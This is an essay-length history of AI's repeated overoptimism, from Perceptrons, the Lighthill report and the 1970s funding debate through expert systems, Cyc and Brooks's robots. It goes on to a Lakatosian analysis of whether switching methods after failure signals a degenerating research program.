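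Minsky responded in 1974 by proposing a new way to organize knowledge, using "frames", or ready-made outlines of familiar situations. A frame for a birthday party would have places for the presents, the games and the cake, and assumptions to use when a story doesn't mention them. Winograd also turned to languages for representing knowledge. Both accepted that micro-worlds had left out something essential, and expected better-organized symbols to supply it. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) had instead taken such slow progress as a sign that AI had a false picture of knowledge.

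### What "Perceptrons" proved

Neural networks offered an alternative to symbolic methods, but Minsky and Papert had published a discouraging book about them, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. The book was named after machines that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built with Navy money. In the simple version that the book analyzes, a layer of fixed detectors responds to parts of a picture, and a single trainable unit adds up their weighted outputs.

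The basic limitation shows up with just two inputs. Suppose a light has two switches and should be on when exactly one of them is up. A single unit gives each switch a weight and turns the light on when the total for the raised switches is above some threshold. With both switches down, the total is zero and the light should be off, so the threshold can't be below zero. Each switch has to turn the light on by itself, so each weight must be above the threshold. But then the two weights together are above it too, so any weights that work for the other cases wrongly turn the light on when both switches are up.

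Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. To tell whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd, the machine needs at least one detector that examines every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs a detector that examines more and more points as the picture gets larger. The machine therefore can't solve these problems by combining many small local observations.

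The proofs don't apply to networks with more than one layer of trainable units. A second layer solves the problem of the two switches. One unit detects that at least one switch is up, another detects that both are, and a third subtracts the second answer from the first. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the units in the middle. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to several layers to be "sterile", and presented this as a judgment that others should check. Their judgment was wrong, since every large language model is a network with many trained layers. The theorems justified giving up on only one simple design, but funding for neural networks in general soon fell to almost nothing, according to the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Muehlhauser cites.

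### The Lighthill report

In Britain the doubts became official. The Science Research Council, which gave grants to universities, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished in July 1972.

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided AI research into three categories. Category A, "Advanced Automation", was practical work such as recognizing printed characters or assembling products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, for "Bridge" or "Building Robots", was supposed to connect the other two, and included general problem solvers, game-playing programs and robots with hands and eyes. Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in A and C and almost none in B, and concluded that A and C did not need a bridge. He expected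 the field to split up within twenty-five years.

His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. Programs did well only when programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem, and general-purpose programs had always disappointed on actual problems. Chess programs played like good English club players, and he mostly credited the people who had written the rules for judging a position. He admired SHRDLU, but pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for a slow conversation about blocks, and that a wider subject would bring on the explosion again.

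Lighthill also used the record of failed forecasts as evidence. While he prepared his survey, "able and respected scientists" wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out before believing these. He was right to doubt both dates. But he also wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s machines were reading handwritten addresses and checks in large numbers.

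The council printed four replies with the survey. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote that B should stand for "Basic" research, which aimed to discover the general principles of intelligent behavior and had produced most of the field's new ideas. He said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, which was why they worked on rules of thumb. He thought it was an open question whether such rules could cope with a very large store of knowledge, and Lighthill's pessimism about it seemed to him "almost an act of faith". But he also thought that most British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum at once.

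Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their views. He compared experimental robots to wind tunnels. He argued that the science of aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft engineering to the study of bird flight, and that AI was looking for a similar science. The chemist and cognitive scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought that AI's main value was in making theories of the mind precise enough to test. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of unrelated activities.

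Sutherland and Michie had a good point about Lighthill's categories. He counted anything useful in B as a contribution to A or C, so B was almost bound to look empty. For instance, he treated SHRDLU mainly as a contribution to the psychology of language. But his observation about general-purpose programs didn't depend on the categories, and none of the replies named a general program that had succeeded on a large practical problem.

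An introduction to the online copy of Lighthill's report says the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. One history that Muehlhauser quotes says the government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Large-scale public money returned only in 1983, with Alvey, a national computing program.

### Did funding collapse in the 1970s?

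Many accounts call the years from about 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", a period when funding for AI and interest in it fell after the field failed to meet expectations. In the United States, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) had given MIT and Stanford large sums with few conditions during the 1960s, but in the 1970s it demanded military results. Hans Moravec blamed his colleagues' promises. He said that their first proposals had been much too optimistic, and that because they felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, "they promised more", until some officials lost patience.

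In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the usual story. He points out that Congress restricted the agency's research because of Vietnam-era worries about military influence over universities. The restriction would have hurt AI laboratories even if they had kept every promise. He also writes that the research council commissioned Lighthill's survey specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, the British cuts resulted partly from a dispute over one group, and Lighthill's verdict was less independent than it seems.

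Haigh's figures come from the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, when the winter should have been at its worst, it had 3,500. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nilsson, in a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, goes further and calls the decade from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He acknowledges the trouble over basic research but says the promise of useful applications kept up overall funding from government and industry.

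Membership figures measure interest, not money, so they are compatible with serious cuts at MIT and Stanford. Haigh accepts that a few prominent laboratories may have suffered, and suggests that their researchers' memoirs shaped the story of a general winter. The evidence supports a collapse of funding for American machine translation after 1966, for neural networks after 1969, and for much British AI after 1973, but not a collapse of the whole field. In a sequel in Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates the real AI winter to the end of the 1980s boom in expert systems and describes it as a two-decade slump.

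## Did expert systems, Cyc and robots repeat the pattern, from 1975 to 2006?

By the mid-1970s, failures in translation, problem solving and story understanding had led many researchers to conclude that machines need knowledge. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, recalls the slogan of the period as "in the knowledge lies the power". Most of those who acted on this conclusion tried to give a program a specialist's knowledge of one narrow job, though Douglas Lenat tried to give one the everyday knowledge that everybody has. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, rejected the conclusion and built robots that stored almost no knowledge.

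### How an expert system worked

An expert system applies if-then rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task. A separate program, the inference engine, works out which rules apply. The best-known commercial example, R1, completed orders for Digital Equipment Corporation, which assembled each computer from many parts to suit the customer. The following invented rules show how such a system works.

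1. If the order includes a large disk drive, add a disk controller.
2. If the order includes a disk controller and the main cabinet has no free slot, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order includes a second cabinet, add a second power supply.

Suppose a customer orders a large disk drive for a machine whose cabinet is already full. The drive triggers the first rule, which adds a controller. The controller triggers the second rule, which adds a cabinet, and the new cabinet triggers the third, which adds a power supply. The customer didn't order the power supply, but the machine wouldn't run without it. The system can also print the chain of rules so an engineer can check the reasoning. With rules about bacteria instead, the same inference engine can help diagnose infections.

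By 1986 R1 was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook, as quoted by Muehlhauser. Other accounts give $40 million as the total over six years. Even on the lower figure, R1 was a commercial success. By 1988 DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 more in development. It estimated its savings at $10 million a year, or about $100,000 for each system in use.

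The weaknesses of expert systems appeared when a case fell outside their rules. In one example from the period, a medical program concludes that a rusty car has measles because the user has told it that the patient has reddish spots. Researchers called such systems "brittle". A human specialist usually notices when a case is outside their expertise and falls back on common sense, which expert systems lacked.

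The rules also needed constant maintenance. Suppose Digital introduces a disk drive with a built-in controller. The first rule is now wrong, and because the rules form a chain, the system orders an unnecessary controller, then a cabinet and power supply to go with it. Someone has to find the faulty rule and check every rule that depends on it. R1 couldn't learn from its mistakes, and by the early 1990s it had become too expensive to maintain.

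Senator adds a more ordinary reason for disappointment, that expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so even a very good diagnostic program saved little time. Companies that sold empty expert systems for customers to fill with their own rules also did badly, because collecting the rules was the main expense.

The market for the specialized computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. But the technique survived in the rule processing that Oracle and other companies built into their database software, where few people thought of it as AI. Wilson (2025) reports in *NLP Meets the World* that the computer scientist James Hendler has argued that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems despite their success in industry, and turned to topics on which they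 had made less progress. If Hendler is right, the field's record looks somewhat worse than it was, because its successes stopped counting as AI.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers and set aside about $850 million. The machines were supposed to hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people. The project ended in 1992 without reaching these goals.

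Other governments and companies had taken it seriously. Britain started the Alvey program, and American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, or MCC. The Pentagon's DARPA began a Strategic Computing Initiative that by 1985 had spent $100 million on 92 projects. Its self-driving military vehicle never entered service. But a planning program called DART did so well in the 1991 Gulf War that, by some accounts, it repaid everything the agency had ever spent on AI.

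### The 1984 warning of an "AI winter"

Some researchers expected trouble while funding was still coming in. At the field's main American conference in 1984, a panel discussed whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it with a worst case for the next five years, in which DARPA's vehicles would fail to roll, the Fifth Generation project and every startup would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to avoid the word "AI". He said that some people called this the "AI Winter", an echo of "nuclear winter". He told the audience, "I don't think this scenario is very likely to happen", though he is often remembered as having predicted it.

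Roger Schank, whose story programs Searle had criticized, was gloomier. Ten years earlier Eugene Charniak had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he said. "I haven't done them." He now thought that fifty years might not be enough. He worried that large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read one book, and that the companies would blame the field when those groups produced nothing. He worried even more that students would think that building another expert system was science.

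John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had developed R1, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon the field. He thought they would just become better informed. Someone in the audience then asked for examples of successful systems other than R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". McDermott named several, but for those outside Digital he couldn't say how much money they saved or how regularly anyone used them.

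Much of the worst case came true. In 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding severely. By the early 1990s most of the companies that made the specialized computers had failed. This time prominent researchers had publicly warned about inflated expectations three years before the cuts, but they could not lower them.

### Why Lenat started Cyc

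Before Lenat worked on common sense, he wrote programs that made discoveries. His 1976 doctoral project, AM, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered the prime numbers but then stopped producing new ideas. Its successor, EURISKO, could also create its own rules of thumb. It helped Lenat win a national tournament in a game of space battles in 1981, though he gave himself 60 percent of the credit. EURISKO eventually stopped producing new ideas too.

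In a 1984 paper quoted in *Cyc*, Liu's long critical history of Lenat's work, Lenat and a colleague admitted that they "did not perceive until writing this paper" how much knowledge they had put into AM's basic building blocks. AM had done well because its programming language happened to suit mathematics. Lenat decided that people don't run out of new ideas as AM did because they can draw analogies from a huge store of everyday knowledge, and that a machine would need a similar store.

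By the 1970s most researchers thought it was hopeless to try to get machines to learn general knowledge by themselves. "Many of them just gave up," John McCarthy recalls in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*. Lenat accepted that machines couldn't yet learn such knowledge, and proposed that people type it in. He started Cyc, short for "encyclopedia", at MCC in 1984.

### How Cyc stored common sense

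Lenat's team first planned to enter the contents of encyclopedia articles. They soon saw that they needed to enter the knowledge that articles leave out because readers already have it. One of their early test passages was "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To follow it, a program has to know that death is permanent, that the two men had fought each other in a war, and that someone may still mourn an enemy.

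The team wrote knowledge as assertions in a formal language. They split "John gave Mary a book" into separate assertions that an event was an act of giving, that John was the giver, that Mary was the receiver and that the book was the thing given. Anyone could later add that it happened in August, or in a library, without rewriting the rest. A general rule might be that after an act of giving, the receiver has the thing and the giver doesn't. Cyc could then infer that Mary had the book, although nobody had typed that in.

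Many common-sense rules have exceptions, so Cyc could treat a statement as true by default, such as that a bird could fly unless the bird was known to be a penguin. Other statements are true only in some settings, so the team sorted assertions into contexts. "Socrates is alive", for example, is true for 430 BC but not for 1995. There were more than 20,000 contexts by 2010. Choosing the right one for a new assertion could take a trained person several minutes.

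Cyc also made mistakes that no child would make. It once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it, because its knowledge base included the fact that melted bronze is still bronze but not the fact that a statue has to keep its shape. It also inferred that everyone in the world was a friend of Lenat's, because everyone in its knowledge base was.

Drawing conclusions from so many assertions brought back the combinatorial explosion. The team responded by writing more than a thousand specialized reasoning programs, each fast on one kind of problem. The general-purpose reasoner was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and the team turned it off in 2010. Newell and Simon had made much the same trade after the General Problem Solver, giving up generality for speed.

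### Lenat's milestones

Lenat attached dates to his predictions for Cyc, which makes it easier to judge than most AI projects. Kassan lists the main ones, relying on a 1993 book by the philosopher Jack Copeland. By 1994 Cyc was supposed to contain 30 to 50 percent of "consensus reality" and to add to its knowledge by reading and asking questions. By 2001 it was supposed to have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. Kassan fairly objects that nobody knows how to measure a percentage of consensus reality. The prediction that Cyc would learn by reading is much easier to test, and it did not come true in 1994.

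In 1990 Lenat and his chief collaborator, Ramanathan Guha, published what they called a midterm report, in which they wrote that the project was on schedule. According to Kassan, they concluded with three possible outcomes for the end of the decade, labeled "good", "better" and "best". Even in the best, Cyc would provide only the foundation for "true A.I." in 2015. Kassan treats this as a retreat presented as optimism. The range of outcomes was more careful than Simon's 1957 predictions, but 2015 also passed without true AI.

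Guha left in 1994. A year later *Fortune* quoted him as saying that people generally viewed Cyc as "a failed project", and he described the team as "killing ourselves trying to create a pale shadow of what had been promised". Lenat was still confident. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a century of human labor had gone into about 100,000 concepts and a million handmade assertions, and described applications that he expected soon. In 2002 Cyc's website quoted him as saying, "We stand on the threshold of success."

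Meanwhile, the estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed kept growing. WIRED's *CYC-O*, an interview from the 1990s, records that a million rules had once seemed enough, then two million, then four. Asked why, the project's representative answered, "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are", and said that the project had to add 20 to 40 million more things over the next decade. By 2001 Lenat was talking about 100 million. This growth makes the idea behind Cyc hard to test, because its defenders can always reply that the system needs more facts. Dreyfus argued that no number of such facts would be enough.

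### What became of Cyc

Cyc left MCC in the mid-1990s and became a company, Cycorp. In 2016 Lenat said the general knowledge was essentially done, and that most of what remained was specialist knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a system for the Cleveland Clinic meant to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the program was supposed to return suitable patients and its reasons for choosing each one. This was useful, but expert systems had done the same kind of work in the 1980s.

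Liu puts Cyc's total at 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 years of human labor. He found no evidence that Cyc's common sense gave Cycorp an advantage over companies selling ordinary database tools, and no results on public tests. Cycorp published little after the 1990s, so outsiders can't rule out undisclosed abilities. But if Cycorp had built a machine that could educate itself by reading, it would have had strong reason to show it.

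Erdem (2023), in *Douglas B. Lenat*, announced that Lenat had died on August 31, 2023. Lenat never abandoned the method, but Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* reports that near the end of his life he argued for joining a system like Cyc to large language models. The same article quotes Guha, by then at Google and much warmer toward the project, who called it "incredibly courageous" and credited it with lasting ideas about reasoning at scale and representing context. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it "a magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it himself. In 2025 Liu still saw no sign that Cyc would become generally intelligent.

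### Brooks's robots and Cog

Robots had done badly with stored knowledge too. Shakey and its successors built a central model of the room out of symbols, used it to plan a series of actions, and then carried them out. Hans Moravec later wrote that the best programs of this kind took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

In the mid-1980s Brooks proposed to do without the central model. His robots had layers of simple behaviors, each connecting sensors almost directly to motors. The lowest layer might turn the robot away from anything close, a second might make it wander, and another might steer it toward open space. If someone moves a chair, the robot senses it and turns. No layer contains a map, so the robot has no outdated description to correct. Brooks argued that engineers should start with movement and perception, as evolution had, because these took far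 longer to evolve than language or logic. According to Liu, Lenat dismissed this interest in bodies as "mystical".

The method worked well for simple machines. A company that Brooks co-founded began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002, and early models cleaned a floor without a map of it. But Brooks also had a more ambitious project. In 1993 his group at MIT started building Cog, a humanoid upper body with cameras for eyes. Kassan says that the group aimed first for the intelligence of a six-month-old baby and later for that of a two-year-old, and that Cog never behaved like even a typical six-month-old. Kassan is a hostile source, but Cog certainly never came close to the abilities of a two-year-old, who can talk.

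Kassan also argues that reaching the goal would have proved little. A two-year-old grows into an adult because it already has a human brain, while a robot that copies a two-year-old's behavior might stay at that level forever. This is a good objection to a robot that only imitates, but a weaker one to a robot that learns as a child does, which Brooks's group hoped to build. Expecting to get from robots that avoid chairs to a robot with the mind of a toddler also looks a lot like the first-step fallacy.

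### Did the 1980s boom promise human-level AI?

The commercial boom only partly fits the pattern of failed predictions, because most sellers of expert systems promised narrow tools. Muehlhauser looked for forecasts of human-level AI from this period and concluded that the excitement was mainly about profitable software. A collection of published forecasts he examined has only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power rather than on expert systems. Fortune warned its readers about the first-step fallacy in 1982. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told the magazine, "We're being whipsawed by our history."

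Minsky, who had conceded in 1982 how hard the problem was, didn't oversell expert systems either. In 1984 he and Schank told Fortune that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. In 2003 he called AI research "brain-dead", but Liu writes that he thought Cyc was the only project worth mentioning. Kassan quotes the phrase directly after Guha's verdict on Cyc, which makes it look as if Minsky was dismissing projects like it.

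The objection holds for R1, which did what Digital wanted, but not for the Fifth Generation, Cyc or Cog, whose leaders all aimed at broad human abilities. Lenat's date of 2001 isn't among the three forecasts in the collection, perhaps because he was predicting human-level knowledge and not human-level AI in general. The pattern of a bold promise, a missed date and a new direction therefore continued after 1975, but only in a few ambitious projects.

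People kept trying new approaches. In the 1990s many researchers hoped that programs could learn from data what people had been typing in by hand. In March 2005 newspapers reported that Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, had founded a company to reach human-level AI by modeling the brain.

| Method | Promise | Admitted obstacle | Next direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General problem solvers, from 1957 | One method for many kinds of problem | General systems were "very hard" to build | Programs with specialized knowledge |
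| Micro-worlds, around 1970 | Understanding that would extend beyond toy blocks | The demonstrations didn't extend | Frames and other ways to organize knowledge |
| Expert systems, from the mid-1970s | A specialist's judgment in a narrow job | No common sense, and costly maintenance | Learning from data |
| AM and EURISKO, 1976 to 1984 | Programs that keep making discoveries | They ran out of ideas | Cyc |
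| Cyc, from 1984 | Human-level knowledge by 2001 | People were more ambiguous than expected | Specialist databases, then a proposed link to language models |
| Robots without central models, from the mid-1980s | A machine with a two-year-old's intelligence | Cog never matched a baby (Kassan's verdict, not an admission) | Household robots; elsewhere, models of the brain |

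## Is changing direction after a failure a fault or ordinary science?

Researchers in most fields drop methods that fail, and people usually count that in their favor. But Dreyfus and Kassan took it as a sign of decay when AI researchers did it. Both borrowed their standard from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who wanted to distinguish science from pseudoscience.

### How Lakatos judged a research program

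The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific if its supporters will say in advance what observation would make them give it up. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a BBC radio talk, Lakatos (1973) answered that good scientists don't behave like this. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it was common knowledge that the theory couldn't properly explain the moon's motion, but his followers kept it anyway.

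Lakatos therefore judged whole research programs over time. A program has a "hard core" of claims that its members refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. It also has a "protective belt" of other assumptions, which they change when an observation doesn't fit.

In the 1840s, Uranus was drifting away from the path calculated from Newton's laws. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated its position, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of it. Le Verrier later tried the same remedy on Mercury, whose orbit also didn't match the calculations, and proposed another unknown planet close to the sun. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier responded the same way both times, but the Neptune case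 was a triumph because his adjustment made a new prediction that turned out to be true.

Lakatos called a program progressive if it keeps predicting surprising facts and some of the predictions succeed. His main example was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. Halley said decades in advance that it would return in 1758, and a German farmer who studied astronomy spotted it on Christmas Day of that year. The prediction was remarkable, though Lakatos exaggerated its precision by claiming that Halley calculated the return "to the minute".

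In a degenerating program, people invent theories only to accommodate facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society, but it happened in Russia, and they explained why afterward.

Lakatos said that new research programs "may take decades before they get off the ground", and he saw nothing dishonest in trying to rescue a degenerating one, as long as its record stayed public. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called this position "anarchism in disguise" because it never requires scientists to quit. Feyerabend had a point, since calling a program degenerating describes its record so far, and anyone who says researchers should abandon it needs a further argument.

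### Dreyfus on symbolic AI

In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of his 1972 book, Dreyfus called symbolic AI "a paradigm case" of a degenerating research program. He described such a program as starting with impressive results in a limited domain and growing for as long as researchers can extend the approach to new problems. Progress stops when they meet important phenomena that resist it, and they leave when a better approach appears. In his account, the trouble for symbolic AI began when researchers failed to program computers to understand children's stories.

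This description leaves out novel predictions, which were central to Lakatos's test. But symbolic AI does poorly on that test too, at least after its early years. Its hard core was Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis. The Logic Theorist, an early program built on this idea, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, adds that the program's admirers considered one of the proofs more elegant than the original. The program had not been given that proof, so it was a real surprise. Later additions, such as frames and Cyc's contexts, mostly repaired failures that researchers already knew about.

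Dreyfus quotes Newell and Simon as saying that the main evidence for their hypothesis was "negative evidence", meaning that nobody had a specific rival theory of how intelligence might work. Lakatos would have had some sympathy with this defense, since he held that "there is no refutation without a better theory". But it works only until a rival appears, and one appeared in 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published two volumes on neural networks. The publisher had 6,000 orders waiting on the first day, and Dreyfus compared the speed of symbolic AI's collapse to that of the Soviet Union's.

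Dreyfus was more careful than this comparison suggests. He admitted that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible. He also saw that the number of researchers who had abandoned it was weak evidence against it. He wrote that critics could dismiss his verdict as a report on "a transient sociological phenomenon" unless he could also show that Cyc was doomed.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed several reviews of Dreyfus's book in 1996, including one by John McCarthy. Strom and Darden's twenty-page review, *Is artificial intelligence a degenerating program?* (1996), takes its title question from Dreyfus's use of Lakatos. In *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), the sociologist Harry Collins accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three essential faults in the book.

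### Can a goal degenerate?

Dreyfus made the charge against one method, while Kassan made it against the whole quest for human-level AI, including neural networks and robots. Kassan divided the field into three areas that he called "largely independent and mutually contradictory". In his conclusion he called the quest "a degenerating research program", then corrected himself in parentheses: "or actually, an ever-increasing number of competing ones".

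That correction matters more than Kassan seems to have noticed, because approaches that contradict each other can't share a hard core. The people who wrote rules for Cyc and the people who trained neural networks had the same aim but disagreed about what intelligence is.

Evidence can count against the claim that symbols and rules are enough for intelligence, but not against the goal of building a machine that can do a person's intellectual work. A goal isn't true or false and implies no predictions, so Lakatos's test can't be applied to it. In 2012 the computer scientist Kevin Korb gave a lecture in Melbourne on AI "as a degenerating scientific research program". According to IEET's *A History of AI* (2013), Korb described the goal of the discipline as producing an artifact and asked, "where is the AI?" He listed three answers that people gave: it will never come, it is a decade or two away,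 or it will take many scientists several generations. All three are predictions about whether or when the goal will be reached, so someone could switch from one to another without changing the goal.

Goals are still open to criticism. Inventors worked on perpetual-motion machines for centuries, and the goal was impossible all along. Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in his 1965 report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", and alchemy failed for a different reason. Alchemists couldn't turn lead into gold because chemical reactions rearrange atoms without changing one element into another. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from other elements, using nuclear reactions. So the goal was possible, but no chemical method could have achieved it. In both cases people needed a theory, of energy or of atoms, to learn whether the goal or the methods were at fault, because they couldn't have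 worked it out from the failures alone.

The list is still evidence, though, and we can estimate roughly how much. Suppose someone starts out thinking there's a 50 percent chance that human-level AI is possible with foreseeable technology. If it is possible, they think any one method has a 20 percent chance of achieving it. Six methods are then tried and all fail. If human-level AI is possible, the chance of six failures in a row is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. If it's impossible, six failures are certain. Their estimate that it's possible should therefore fall from 50 percent to 0.26 divided by 1.26, or about 21 percent.

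The result depends heavily on how much the person expected from each method:

| Chance of success given to each method | Belief that human-level AI is possible, after six failures |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 42 percent |
| 20 percent | 21 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.4 percent |

According to Dreyfus, Lenat gave Cyc a 60 percent chance of success. Anyone who believed promises like that about every method should have lost a great deal of confidence when the methods failed. Someone who thought each method was unlikely to work had much less to learn from the failures. The calculation also treats the six methods as independent, but several of the real ones relied on the same idea about symbols, so their failures count more like one failure than four or five.

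### Were neural networks a new excuse?

Neural networks were already a rival to symbolic AI before the symbolic approach disappointed researchers, although the history of AI can sound as if researchers turned to them only afterward. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called modeling the brain "the opposed intuition" to representing the world in symbols. Frank Rosenblatt had acted on that intuition in the 1950s. Chauvet quotes a 1957 report in which Rosenblatt expected devices like his perceptron to eventually be capable of "concept formation, language translation" and solving problems by inductive logic.

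For a long time neural networks, the rival approach, had a record at least as bad. In a leading 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich gave them two sentences and said that no attempt to build learning programs from random networks had met "with any degree of success". Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* quotes this and adds that researchers who continued such work had to call it something else, such as "pattern recognition". As late as 2006, Kassan wrote that a typical network had no more than 64 input units, and he saw no future in them. Dreyfus himself wondered in 1992 whether the network researchers were repeating the 1960s mistake of building their hopes on "ad hoc successes".

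It was reasonable to wonder, and for twenty years nobody could have told him he was wrong. Then in the autumn of 2012, a few weeks before Korb's lecture, a neural network won the main contest in image recognition by a wide margin. Networks later succeeded at translation, as Rosenblatt had expected, and at much else. This history is a good argument for Lakatos's leniency, because anyone who had judged networks "degenerating" in 1983 or 2006 and shut down work on them would have ended the most successful line of research in the field's history.

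Rosenblatt's expectation had no date, so it isn't much like the prediction of Halley's comet's return. A closer match came in 2023, when OpenAI reported that before GPT-4 finished training, it had predicted how well the model would predict text. It had extrapolated from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Symbolic AI never had anything like this. However, OpenAI forecast only a single score, and couldn't tell from it which new things GPT-4 would be able to do.

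The change from symbols to neural networks fits Lakatos's account of progress well. He thought scientists tend to leave a stalled research program for a rival that is advancing, and many who moved to networks in the late 1980s did so for that reason. The changes within symbolic AI look worse, because each new version kept the same hard core of assumptions and added another repair.

Chauvet instead saw a cycle in the same history. He argued that early success, philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulties had come back "almost to the clock" every thirty years since 1958, and that a third round of criticism was starting in 2018, as he wrote. The criticism did come, but instead of stagnating, the field progressed faster over the next eight years than it ever had. Two earlier rounds were also too few to establish a cycle.

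### The hill that doesn't reach the sky

Bar-Hillel, the logician who gave up on perfect machine translation, named the first-step fallacy, and Dreyfus later explained it by comparing it to climbing a hill. Climbing a hill takes a person higher, but that is no reason to think they will reach the sky if they keep climbing.

An early success can be excellent evidence that a goal is reachable if the remaining steps are more of the same. In December 1903 the Wright brothers' longest flight lasted 59 seconds. Less than two years later they stayed up for 39 minutes, and in 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. Someone who had watched the first flights and predicted a Channel crossing would have been reasoning well, because an airplane stays up in the twentieth minute in the same way as in the first. But it would have been the fallacy to predict from the same flights that an improved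 version of the machine would reach the moon, because there is no air in space for its wings to push against.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) blamed the optimism of the time on a belief of this kind. Researchers had early successes and believed that intelligent activities "differ only in their degree of complexity". The successes couldn't show that this belief was true. If it had been, a program that solved logic puzzles would have been partway to one that could follow a conversation.

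Chess programs went from weak play to club level and then to beating the world champion, mostly through faster and better search, with some chess knowledge added by their programmers. Early progress in chess was therefore decent evidence about later progress in chess, but poor evidence about progress in language, which was difficult in a different way.

It also matters who chose the examples. The designers of the 1954 translation demonstration picked all 49 of its sentences. According to Communications of the ACM, Winograd later admitted that the famous dialogue with SHRDLU, his program that talked about toy blocks, was carefully scripted, and that the program never worked reliably even within its tiny world. So even as a first step, SHRDLU achieved less than it appeared to. A skeptic has much weaker grounds for alleging a first-step fallacy when a program succeeds on problems its makers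 have never seen, and continues to do so as the problems get harder.

### Why the promises kept coming

*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) begins with the ten-year predictions that Simon and Newell published in 1958. The mathematician Richard Bellman complained in the same journal that the predictions were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that responsible scientists had a duty to warn the public, though money is the obvious explanation for such predictions. The two wanted to "induce some intellectual leaders in our society" to take an interest in developments they thought were a decade away.

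Garvey sees the predictions as promises that persuaded ARPA, the Pentagon's new research agency, to support AI on an unprecedented scale. The link is less direct than that, because ARPA had no office for computing research until 1962, four years after the predictions appeared, and the office's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, had plenty of ideas of his own. But Moravec's account of researchers who promised more in each new proposal shows that they did have an incentive to overpromise once funding had begun.

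By the late 1970s AI's promises were no longer persuasive, and Garvey argues that Edward Feigenbaum, the leading advocate of expert systems, appealed to a threat instead. In 1981 Feigenbaum praised Japan's Fifth Generation project in an invited speech in Tokyo, then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In a 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck wrote that the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". The Pentagon soon announced its Strategic Computing Initiative, and someone at a conference on the initiative called it a success already because "We've got the money." The European Community also put $1.5 billion into its own program.

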